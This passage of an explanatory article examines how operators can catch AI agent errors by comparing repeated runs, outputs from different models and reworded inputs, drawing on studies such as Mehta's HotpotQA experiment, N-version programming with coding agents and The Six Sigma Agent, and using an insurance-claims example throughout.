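The check works much worse on the second agent, even though its runs disagree on far fewer claims. An operator who sees only the runs might take the lower disagreement as a good sign. Detecting the problem requires someone who knows the correct answers for a sample of claims.

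Settlement amounts can take many values, so two wrong runs may disagree and still raise an alert. For *n* runs, the miss rate is therefore at most E[*p*ⁿ] ÷ E[*p*], which is the rate when only two answers are possible. The range of possible amounts helps catch unstable errors, but it doesn't help with the storm claim, which comes out at $10,000 every time.

### Eight thousand runs

The questions in Mehta's study came from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer requires facts from two of ten supplied paragraphs. The agent could search the titles, read a paragraph and submit an answer. For each question, Mehta counted the different action sequences across the ten runs. The average ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

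All four models were more accurate on questions where their behaviour varied less. On questions with one or two sequences, they were right 82% to 87% of the time. On questions with four or more, accuracy ranged from 41% for Gemini 3 Pro to 65% for Llama.

Mehta then tested how well such measures separate wrong majority answers from right ones, using AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best measure for each model scored between 0.62 and 0.78 and, with the cutoffs Mehta chose, flagged 50% to 64% of the wrong answers. Mehta reports only the best measure for each model, so an operator who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

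The agents' own confidence ratings were worse at detecting failures than the consistency of their runs. On 100 of the questions, three of the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. These ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55 at detecting failures, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency. Combining the two did no better than consistency alone.

### Voting and filtering

An operator who runs the same input three times can take the majority answer, or release an answer only if all three agree. In Mehta's data, taking the majority answer raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points over a single run. Requiring all three to agree raised accuracy among the released answers by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but only 54% to 62% of answers met that requirement.

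The second invented agent behaves the same way. Its majority vote leaves the error rate at 10%, because the stable errors win every vote and the votes on the coin-toss claims are wrong half the time. Filtering at least withholds most of the coin-toss claims. Mehta attributes the weak result for voting to early wrong actions that commit an agent to a wrong path, and contrasts it with gains of 5 to 17 points that earlier work reported for models answering in a single step. Those gains came from other models and tasks, so working in several steps instead of one may explain only part of the difference.

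Mehta does not report miss rates for the agreement check, but they can be estimated. GPT-5's three runs agreed on 55.2% of the questions, and 11.9% of those answers were wrong, so it gave a unanimous wrong answer on about 6.6% of all questions. A single run was wrong on 20.4%. Dividing 6.6% by 20.4% gives a miss rate of about 32%. The last two columns of the table were calculated in this way.

| Model | Single run right | Majority of three right | All three agree | Unanimous answers right | Miss rate (derived) | False-alarm rate (derived) |
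|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 32% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 61.8% | 87.8% | 41% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 62% | 34% |

If GPT-5's rates held for the insurer's 1,000 claims, and 100 of the amounts were wrong at the start, the check would release about 550 right amounts and 32 wrong ones. That means it would release 58% of all amounts, and 5.5% of those released would be wrong. The process would use three times as much computation.

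Claude was the most accurate model, but comparing repeated runs exposed a smaller share of its errors than of Llama's. Mehta found that 61% of Claude's wrong majority answers came on questions where its runs took at most two different paths, compared with 25% for Llama.

Gemini's result is the most discouraging in the table, since its unanimous answers were barely more accurate than its single ones. The paths it took were more informative. Checking for more than four different sequences of actions in ten runs flagged 54% of its wrong majority answers and, by a similar calculation, only about 8% of its right ones. Gemini apparently often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. An operator who logs tool calls can therefore compare the steps as well as the results.

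More runs help to a limited extent. When Mehta required five matching answers from GPT-5, 48% of answers were released and 90.2% of those were correct, which implies a miss rate of about 23%. Three matches are weak evidence even that an answer is stable, because an amount the agent reaches in only half its runs will still come up three times in a row one time in eight.

The agreement check needs no examples with known answers. Mehta found that it performed about as well as a standard method that uses the correct answers to 70% of the questions to set the limit, then applies it to the rest. But an operator without known answers still cannot tell whether the check misses 26% of errors or 62%. Mehta also warns that filtering may withhold a disproportionate share of rare question types or minority-language inputs. At an insurer, customers with unusual policies could therefore wait longer.

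### How the scoring affects these figures

Mehta counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. Claude scored 81.5% under this lenient rule but only 43.6% when its answers had to match the reference exactly. The model rankings and the link between consistency and accuracy held under both rules.

The rule also rejected some correct answers, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference had "Pasek & Paul". An annotator reviewed 52 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question but was marked wrong, and judged about 30% of them to be correct answers in different wording. The derived miss rates therefore probably overstate how common stable errors are. However, a rule that accepts partial matches can pass a wrong answer that contains the right words.

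Differences in wording may also add to the false alarms. Mehta's formula treats two answers as agreeing only if they are identical. If the experiment applied it literally, "Kelly Osbourne" in one run and "Kelly Lee Osbourne" in another would count as a disagreement. Dollar amounts are easier to compare, so a claims agent might have fewer false alarms of this kind.

### When the questions are hard

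Hard questions tend to produce both errors and disagreement, so difficulty might explain the link between consistency and accuracy. To test this, Mehta sorted the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. On the 132 easy questions, Gemini, Llama and GPT-5 were still 7 to 17 points more accurate when they behaved consistently. Claude showed no difference, perhaps because it got more than 90% of the easy questions right either way. After a statistical adjustment for difficulty, the link remained significant for the same three models, though it was weak for GPT-5 and Llama.

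A sign that a question is difficult is still useful to an operator if it points to wrong answers. The more serious problem is that on the 36 hardest questions, which the models usually failed, consistent behaviour accompanied a wrong answer more often than a right one. The four models behaved consistently in 61 cases on these questions, and the scoring marked 52 of them wrong. Even after removing the 30% of those that the annotator considered correct, about 36 of the 61 were wrong.

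Mehta also ran the four models five times on each of 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 1,000 runs in all. Claude varied least in the number of steps it took, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama, the same order as on HotpotQA. Mehta has success rates for only ten of the 50 tasks. The experiment supports the idea that some models are generally more repeatable than others, but it doesn't test whether agreement between runs indicates correct code.

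### Success at least once and success every time

Benchmarks often summarise repeated runs with pass@*k*, the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k*, the share on which all *k* succeed. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For the invented agent with stable errors, pass@3 is 93.75% and pass^3 is 86.25%. For the agent with the same 10% error rate on every claim, the figures are 99.9% and 72.9%.

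An operator can use pass@*k* to estimate the largest share of tasks on which the agreement check could miss an error. Runs can agree on a wrong answer only if every run is wrong, and pass@*k* excludes exactly those tasks. If pass@3 is 93.75%, at most 6.25% of tasks can pass a three-run check with a wrong answer. The difference between pass@*k* and pass^*k* is the share of tasks with both right and wrong runs, where repeated runs may expose an error.

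The drop from one run to several also indicates how much an agent's success rate varies between tasks. Mehta cites an earlier result on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, where GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of single attempts but completed only 25% of tasks eight times in a row. If its chance of success had been 60% on every task, that 25% would have been below 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others.

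In the Princeton study of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues gave each task a consistency score of (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 0 if half of the runs succeed and 1 if all of them do, but an agent that always fails also scores 1. With many runs, the invented agent with stable errors would score 0.90 and the other 0.64, although the agreement check works far better on the second.

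Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the summary published with the study's online results, reports a substantial gap between pass@*k* and pass^*k* for every model, the newest from mid-2026. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs vary more. Agents were also more consistent from run to run in the kinds of action they chose than in the order of those actions.

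Newer models are still far from repeatable on messy everyday work. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* relays a TechCrunch report on ShellBench, a benchmark in which agents work with emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. GPT-6 Astra scored best, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents across the tested systems recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. An error that common will often occur in two or three runs of the same input.

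A single test run can also mislead an operator who is choosing a model. Mehta repeatedly drew one run per question from the 8,000 runs and ranked the four models by accuracy. In 29.3% of the draws, the ranking differed from the one based on all runs.

### Simple questions, repeated and varied

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google published a benchmark that tests repetition and small variations together. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 elementary questions in families of four closely related prompts. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

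The five best of the 18 models were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They also scored 100% on pass@4, because they succeeded at least once in every family of variants. But their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when a family counted only if the model got all its variants right across repeated runs. The gap between these two measures reached 80 points for the weakest models. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months.

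Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore contains more questions that models tend to get wrong than ordinary use would, so these percentages do not estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general.

The headline scores only partly show whether the failing prompts failed every time or only sometimes. Suppose each prompt either always failed or never did. The model with the 80.5% family score was wrong in at most 4.5% of single attempts, allowing for rounding, so at most 4.5% of the prompts could have failed every time. Even if each of those prompts were in a different family, they would have caused no more than 18% of the families to fail. The model failed 19.5% of the families, so at least some of its prompts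 must have failed in one run and succeeded in another.

Random errors that are equally likely on every answer do not fit the scores either. Each family has 16 answers, from four runs of four prompts. A model with a 98% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right in about 72% of families, and one with a 96% chance would do so in about 52%. The actual scores were far higher, so the errors clustered in particular families. If the model with the best family score, 92.4%, was also the one with 98% accuracy, its errors could even have come entirely from prompts that failed in every run. If 2% of prompts failed every time, each in a different family, 8% of families would fail, close to the actual 7.6%. However, a few families with occasional failures in all four prompts would produce the same totals.

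Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Without knowing this, the operator of a claims agent that reads scans and photographs might expect more computation to correct such errors.

### Changing the input slightly

A small change to the input can sometimes expose an error that repeats on every run, if the error depends on how the form presents the information. Suppose the agent applied the storm deductible twice because the claim form listed the house and the garage on separate lines. If the form instead listed one total of $12,000, the agent might subtract the $1,000 deductible once and arrive at $11,000. The two results would then differ and trigger an alert.

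In the earlier example, suppose the agent gets the 50 permanently wrong claims wrong only in their original form, and has an even chance of getting them right with each rewording. The other 100 troublesome claims remain coin tosses. If the operator uses the original form for the first run and a different rewording for each of the other two, the check would miss 25 of the 100 first-run errors instead of 62.5. The benefit could be smaller in practice because the even chance is only an assumption, and rearranging the form may not help if the agent misunderstands the clause itself.

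Rabanser and colleagues tested several kinds of change separately. They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning, and they changed the format of the data and the names in the tool interfaces. Most models handled the altered formats and simulated tool faults well, but many were sensitive to rewording. This suggests that an operator is more likely to get a different result by rephrasing the instruction than by reordering the fields of a record.

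A different result after rewording is not necessarily a better one. Rabanser and colleagues divided accuracy with reworded instructions by accuracy with the original ones. If rewording corrects ten wrong answers and spoils ten right ones, this ratio stays at 1, although 20 answers have changed. The ratio therefore measures how well average accuracy holds up, but not how many stable errors the rewording would expose.

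Varying the input also takes more care than rerunning it, because the operator can compare the answers directly only if the correct answer stays the same. The variants in Humanity's First Exam can have different correct answers, which suits a benchmark with an answer key but not a live check. A careless rewording may also make the task harder or drop a condition, and any disagreement this causes is a false alarm.

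An operator can also change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, a method software engineers call metamorphic testing. Raising the storm deductible from $1,000 to $1,500 should lower the payout by $500. The agent that subtracts the deductible once per building would lower it by $1,000, from $10,000 to $9,000, and a script could detect the discrepancy. The test can reveal a stable error without anyone knowing the right amount for that claim, but only where someone who understands the policy has written down a suitable rule for the expected effect.

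*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) describes a security experiment in which a model repeated both correct findings and misses. Six models searched the source code of four WordPress plugins (add-ons for websites), each with one known security flaw. Each model searched each plugin three times with each of five different instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with the same outcome in all three runs for 95% of the 20 combinations of plugin and instruction. Its detection rates imply that it found the flaw every time in nine combinations, missed it every time in ten and varied in one, so rerunning it would have exposed almost none of its misses.

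Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in 35% of combinations in each of the three rounds, but only half of its combinations had the same outcome every time. An insurer that reran a batch and compared only the number of approved claims or the total payout could miss similar differences, so it needs to compare the results claim by claim.

Changing the instruction made more difference. Models generally did better when the instruction named the type of flaw to look for, and a short instruction of this kind gave the best results for three of the six. The operator would need a separate instruction for each common type of error, for example one for deductibles and one for duplicate invoices. Even so, none of the six models found the flaw in one plugin, Responsive Lightbox, in any of 90 attempts, which included identical reruns and all five instructions. That flaw allowed an attacker to store malicious code on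 a website.

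## Does rerunning with a different model catch what the same model repeats?

A different model catches some of the errors that one model repeats, but fewer than it would if models made mistakes independently. A 2026 study of program code tested majority voting among three programs. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would allow when at least two models wrote the programs, and 27% when one model wrote all three. A divergence alert can catch more errors than voting because it is triggered whenever two results differ, even if both are wrong.

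Here the second model does the whole task, starting from the same file, whereas in the earlier pilot the reviewer from another model family only judged finished answers.

### Programs by separate teams

Software engineers have studied this idea since the 1970s as N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification and run them on the same input. A voter then compares the outputs and selects the majority result if they differ. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, two programs fail together on one input in a million.

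The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program evaluated 15 mostly geometric conditions and returned 241 yes-or-no values, including the launch decision. After each program had passed 200 random tests, they ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 values differed from those of a reference program.

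Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. The shared faults appeared at both universities.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required.

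Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Extra programs can still be useful, however. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that majority votes of three programs from the experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some of these triples were less reliable than some single programs.

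### When a second model beats a second run

Eckhardt and Lee's formula for repeated runs assumes that every run comes from the same process. Littlewood and Miller extended it to two different processes in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They had programming methods in mind, but the mathematics also applies to two models. Let *p*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) be the probability that model A is wrong on input *x*, and *p*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) the same for model B. On any one input the runs are independent, so both are wrong with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) × *p*<sub>B</sub>(*x*). Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

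E[*p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub>] = E[*p*<sub>A</sub>] × E[*p*<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(*p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both models, and zero if difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other. It is negative if inputs that are difficult for A tend to be easy for B, in which case joint errors are rarer than they would be if the models erred independently.

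Running model A twice gives a joint error rate of E[*p*<sub>A</sub>²], so model B is the better second run when E[*p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub>] is smaller than E[*p*<sub>A</sub>²]. Because (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)² cannot be negative, the joint error rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for the two same-model pairs, but it can be higher than the rate for two runs of the better model.

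The invented agent with stable errors shows how much the overlap matters. It always fails on 50 of the 1,000 claims and fails half the time on another 100. Suppose the second model has the same error pattern on a different set of claims. As before, each claim has only two possible answers.

| Second run | Covariance | Claims on which both are wrong | First-run errors missed | Right answers flagged |
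|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | 0.065 | 75 | 75% | 2.8% |
| Other model, shares 25 stable errors and no others | 0.015 | 25 | 25% | 8.3% |
| Other model, unrelated difficulties | 0 | 10 | 10% | 10.0% |
| Other model, no troublesome claims in common | −0.01 | 0 | 0% | 11.1% |

The second model catches more errors than a rerun of the first, but it also raises more false alarms because it makes mistakes on claims that the first model gets right. A weak second model can catch fewer errors and still raise more false alarms. If it always failed on all 150 of the claims that give the first model trouble, it would miss all 100 first-run errors, while a simple rerun would miss 75.

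### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI, using the original specification. They had 23 models each attempt the program in three programming languages, for 69 attempts in total. The models ran through five coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex. Forty-eight attempts produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and these programs were then tested on a million random inputs.

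| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | 115.36 |

Programs failed together on the same input 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Using a different coding agent helped only a little. Ron and colleagues compared all pairs of programs in which both had at least one failure, and found that 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%).

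They then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and counted a group as failing on an input if at least two of its members failed on it. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

Voting contributed less to these improvements than it first appears. Of the 48 single programs, 27 had no failures. Of the 11,844 perfect groups, 10,296 contained at least two of those programs, which guaranteed a correct majority. The program with 10,469 failures also accounts for over half of the single-program mean. Without it, the mean would be about 173.

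Ron and colleagues do not report how the remaining failures overlap, but their published totals fit if 18 programs all fail on the same block of 419 inputs. A group loses the vote on that block if it contains two or three of the 18, and 5,406 groups do. Two other programs that share about ten failures would cause 46 more groups to fail. The total of 5,452 failing groups equals the number left after subtracting the 11,844 perfect ones, and this pattern also reproduces the mean of 130.99.

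On this reading, 37.5% of the programs had the shared fault and 31.3% of the groups failed because of it. Voting removed the exceptional program's many separate failures but did little to reduce failures from the shared fault. If more than half of the programs had shared the fault, voting would have made those failures more frequent.

### What the programs got wrong

The most common fault affected two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points do not fit. The Rust programs failed only on these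 two conditions and also had 419 coincident failures, so this mistake very probably explains the shared block.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their fault analysis only partly supports this, because in it they describe the circumcircle as an incorrect shortcut. The clearest ambiguity affects two other conditions, which involve angles. A program can compare either an angle with a limit or the complementary angle with a corresponding limit. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when the comparison function ignores small differences.

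Knight and Leveson had seen a similar problem with cosines and attributed it to the programmers' poor grasp of numerical analysis. They did not think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

What an operator should do depends on which explanation is right. If a policy clause has two reasonable readings, the insurer can clarify it in the instructions for every model. Clearer wording is less likely to help if the models understand the clause but all use the same wrong method of calculation.

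None of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed, so comparing the other programs with any one of them would have exposed every failure in this test. An accurate second program was enough here, whether or not it came from a different model. The experiment cannot show how much better a different model is than a rerun, because each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program.

### Votes across twelve models

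A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), directly compares same-model and mixed groups. The researchers had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts for each combination. They chose problems that were neither trivial nor hopeless for earlier models, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

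On ordinary test inputs, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8% did. Part of this overlap may be because some tests are harder than others. An operator has the same problem whatever the cause, because both models can get a difficult claim wrong.

Nogueira and colleagues measured reliability as the share of programs, or groups of programs, that pass every test for a problem. It rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for a majority vote of five. If the programs had failed independently, it would have risen to about 0.95, so voting achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. With three programs, it achieved 43%.

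| How the programs were grouped | Share of possible gain, three programs | Share of possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% | 44% |
| One programming language | 37% | 37% |
| At least two languages | 44% | 44% |
| One style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| At least two styles | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt helped least. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap of any pair, and groups of three drawn from them achieved 59% of the possible gain. Combinations of weak models did much worse, and one pair became less reliable when it voted in groups of five.

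No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. An operator that wants the best answer without human review might therefore be better off using the strongest model alone than letting weaker ones outvote it. A weaker model might still be useful for raising alerts if it is right about some claims that the strongest model gets wrong.

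The twelve models did not include the largest frontier systems, and contest problems are much tidier than insurance claims. In this sample, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail together. Newer models may share fewer errors, though this study is not enough to confirm it.

### The argument for independent errors

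In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) reach a far more optimistic conclusion. They divide a task into small steps, have several models perform each step, and take the answer with the most votes. They aim for 3.4 errors per million steps, the manufacturing quality standard known as Six Sigma.

They assume that runs with different random seeds err independently, and cite earlier evidence that varied sampling makes this effectively true for reasoning tasks. They also assume that runs which do err rarely agree on the same wrong answer. If each run is wrong with probability *p*, a majority of five is wrong with probability

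10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

For *p* = 5%, the formula gives an error rate of 0.116%, so five inexpensive runs would do better than a single model with a 1% error rate. Patel and colleagues report that 13 runs reduce the rate to 3.4 per million, but the same formula gives about 1.0 per million. According to their appendix, the error figures follow from the formula, so the headline result seems to be calculated rather than based on observed errors.

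Confirming a very low error rate by counting errors takes a very large test. By the rule that Littlewood and colleagues use, an operator needs about 4,600 correct results in a row to be 99% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. To show that it is below 3.4 per million, the operator would need about 1.35 million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately developed versions of a program fail independently at such extreme levels of reliability, and that other arguments are too weak for engineers to take this independence for granted.

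The system also starts each step with five runs, not 13, and adds more only when the vote is contested. With independent 5% errors, four or five of the first five runs would be wrong in about 30 steps per million. If those wrong answers matched, the system would accept them immediately, and these errors alone would put it above its target error rate.

The reported disagreements do not fit the assumption of independent errors well either. A vote of five runs can be contested only if at least two of them differ from the right answer. If each run independently had a 5% chance of error, this would happen in 2.3% of steps, but Patel and colleagues report contested votes in about 11%. Some of the difference may come from ambiguous tasks, or from software that treats two wordings of the same answer as different.

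In Mehta's repeated runs, GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer all three times on about 6.6% of questions. If its errors had been independent across all questions, all three runs would have been wrong on 0.85%.

Patel and colleagues do relax the independence assumption. They suppose that a share *ρ* of cases has fully shared errors and that the runs are independent in the rest:

error rate of the vote = (1 − *ρ*) × error rate if independent + *ρ* × *p*.

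The reported correlation between different model families is about 0.08. If each run has a 5% error rate, shared errors alone contribute 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, and more runs cannot reduce that number. Meeting the target of 3.4 errors per million with 13 runs would require a correlation below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues say the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but an algebraic error makes their formula for the highest tolerable correlation give one minus the correct value.

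They also wrongly present the relaxed formula as an upper limit on the error rate. For the invented agent with stable errors, the correlation between runs is 0.72, and the formula gives an error rate of 8.0% for a majority vote of three runs, but the actual rate is 10%.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. If the correlation really is 0.08 and the relaxed formula is roughly right, the majority of five runs with 5% error each would be wrong in about 0.5% of cases, a tenth of the error rate of a single run.

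### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Both code studies record only whether each program passed or failed, so their results do not translate directly into miss rates for an alert. Two programs that fail on the same input have a coincident failure. If their wrong outputs are also the same, it is an identical failure. An alert based on differences between outputs can miss only identical failures or wrong results that differ by no more than the alert's limit.

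Suppose $3,000 of the $12,000 storm damage is on the garage invoice. One model applies the deductible once per building and arrives at $10,000. Another applies the deductible correctly but leaves out the garage and arrives at $8,000. Both are wrong, but the difference triggers an alert. If the second model instead makes the same deductible error as the first, both arrive at $10,000 and no alert follows.

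To calculate the miss rate, an operator needs to know how often the models give each wrong answer. Let *a*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) and *b*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) be the probabilities that models A and B return answer *y* on input *x*. The probability that they agree on a wrong answer is the sum of *a*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) × *b*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) over all wrong answers *y*. This equals *p*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) × *p*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) when only one wrong answer is possible, and is usually smaller when there are several. For example, if both models are always wrong on a claim, and each gives $10,000 half the time and $8,000 the other half, their answers match only half the time.

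Programs with the same fault may still give different results. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 partly correct solutions to one problem and found 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most came from the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, instead of the arrangement of values within it. Comparing the programs' outputs could expose this mistake on any input where some fail and others do not.

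With the shared circle fault, wrong outputs are less likely to differ. Each condition has only two possible values, so programs that get the same condition wrong will usually produce identical outputs. An alert raised whenever the three programs disagree would still do much better than a majority vote. If 18 of the 48 programs have the fault, a majority vote releases wrong results in 5,406 groups of three. The alert would miss the fault only in the 816 groups where all three programs have it. In the other 4,590, the one program without the fault would disagree with the other two.

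If the first program is one of the 18 faulty ones, a second program chosen at random from the other 47 has a 36% chance of sharing the fault. Adding a third program, also chosen at random, lowers the chance that all of them share the fault to 13%. These figures apply to this one fault, in a collection where most programs did not have it.

Engineers have used divergence alerts in safety systems. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs ran on different microprocessors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the flight to continue safely. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs gave different outputs, and neither system had to determine which program was right.

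An operator can catch more cases where both runs are wrong by comparing their intermediate values as well as their final answers. The interceptor programs returned 241 values, only one of which was the launch decision. Two programs could make different mistakes in the intermediate values and still reach the same wrong decision. If a claims agent reported the deductible and invoice total along with the payout, the insurer could compare those values too.

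## How large must a disagreement between runs be to raise an alert?

For dollar amounts, an operator needs two limits, one based on how much the agent's results normally vary between runs and one based on how large a difference matters to the recipient. For yes-or-no decisions, the limit is the number of runs that must match. A stricter limit stops more of the errors that vary between runs, but it also stops more correct results. No limit can stop an error that is the same in every run.

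### Putting results into a common form

Before a program can compare results, it has to recognise when two of them mean the same thing. One run may return "$11,000", another "11000.00" and a third a sentence ending in "eleven thousand dollars". *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes several ways to convert such answers to a common form. A script can parse numbers, dates and multiple-choice letters. For free text, the operator can compute an embedding of each answer, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers with similar embeddings. A language model can also extract the core of each answer first.

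Grouping answers too strictly causes false alarms when equivalent answers look different, while grouping them too loosely hides real disagreements, for instance by treating "covered, less the deductible" as the same answer as "covered". In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), an experiment on the software that serves language models, the original scoring script accepted only the answer format the prompt requested. It marked 13% to 37% of the baseline responses wrong for formatting alone, and roughly quadrupled the number of answers that seemed to change between right and wrong. An insurer can avoid most of these problems by making the agent enter the amount in a fixed field.

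Actions need a common form too. Two runs may open the same invoices in a different order, which is harmless, or one run may skip an invoice. Comparing the exact sequence of actions, as Mehta did, flags both cases, while comparing only the set of files each run opened flags only the skipped invoice, and does so even if the final amounts match.

### Agreement and entropy

The simplest measure of divergence is the agreement score, the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Entropy also takes the other answers into account. If *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of runs that gave answer *k*, then

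entropy = −Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Entropy is zero when all runs agree and highest when every run gives a different answer. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, divides it by the logarithm of the number of runs, so the result always lies between 0 and 1.

| How five runs split | Agreement score | Entropy | Entropy ÷ ln 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
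| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.0 |

The agreement score is the same for 3–2 and 3–1–1 splits, but their entropy differs. Five runs can split in only a few ways, so an operator loses little by using the simpler score.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applies entropy to the meaning of free-text answers instead of their wording. Its method puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other (*Semantic Entropy Probes*, 2024). "The policy covers the garage up to $5,000" entails "the policy covers the garage", but not the reverse, so the two go into separate groups. The original version weights each group by the probability that the model assigned to its answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*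 (2026) criticises this weighting because small changes to the model can shift those probabilities a great deal. An operator who cannot see the probabilities can use the plain shares in the formula above.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They describe confabulations, which are roughly the unstable errors of the earlier sections, as only a subset of hallucinations. The storm claim that comes out at $10,000 on every run has an entropy of zero.

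### How much amounts normally vary

Neither measure accounts for the size of a difference, so $10,999 and $1,000 count as equally different from $11,000. Laboratories handle this with a repeatability limit. *Estimating the repeatability limit* (Bozonnet, 2022) defines it as the value that the difference between two results obtained under the same conditions stays below with 95% probability. ISO's standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), confirmed as current in 2022, sets out how to calculate it.

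Suppose each run returns the claim's average amount plus a random deviation. The deviations are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation *s*. The difference between two runs then has a variance of *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*², and so a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. A normally distributed quantity lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, which gives

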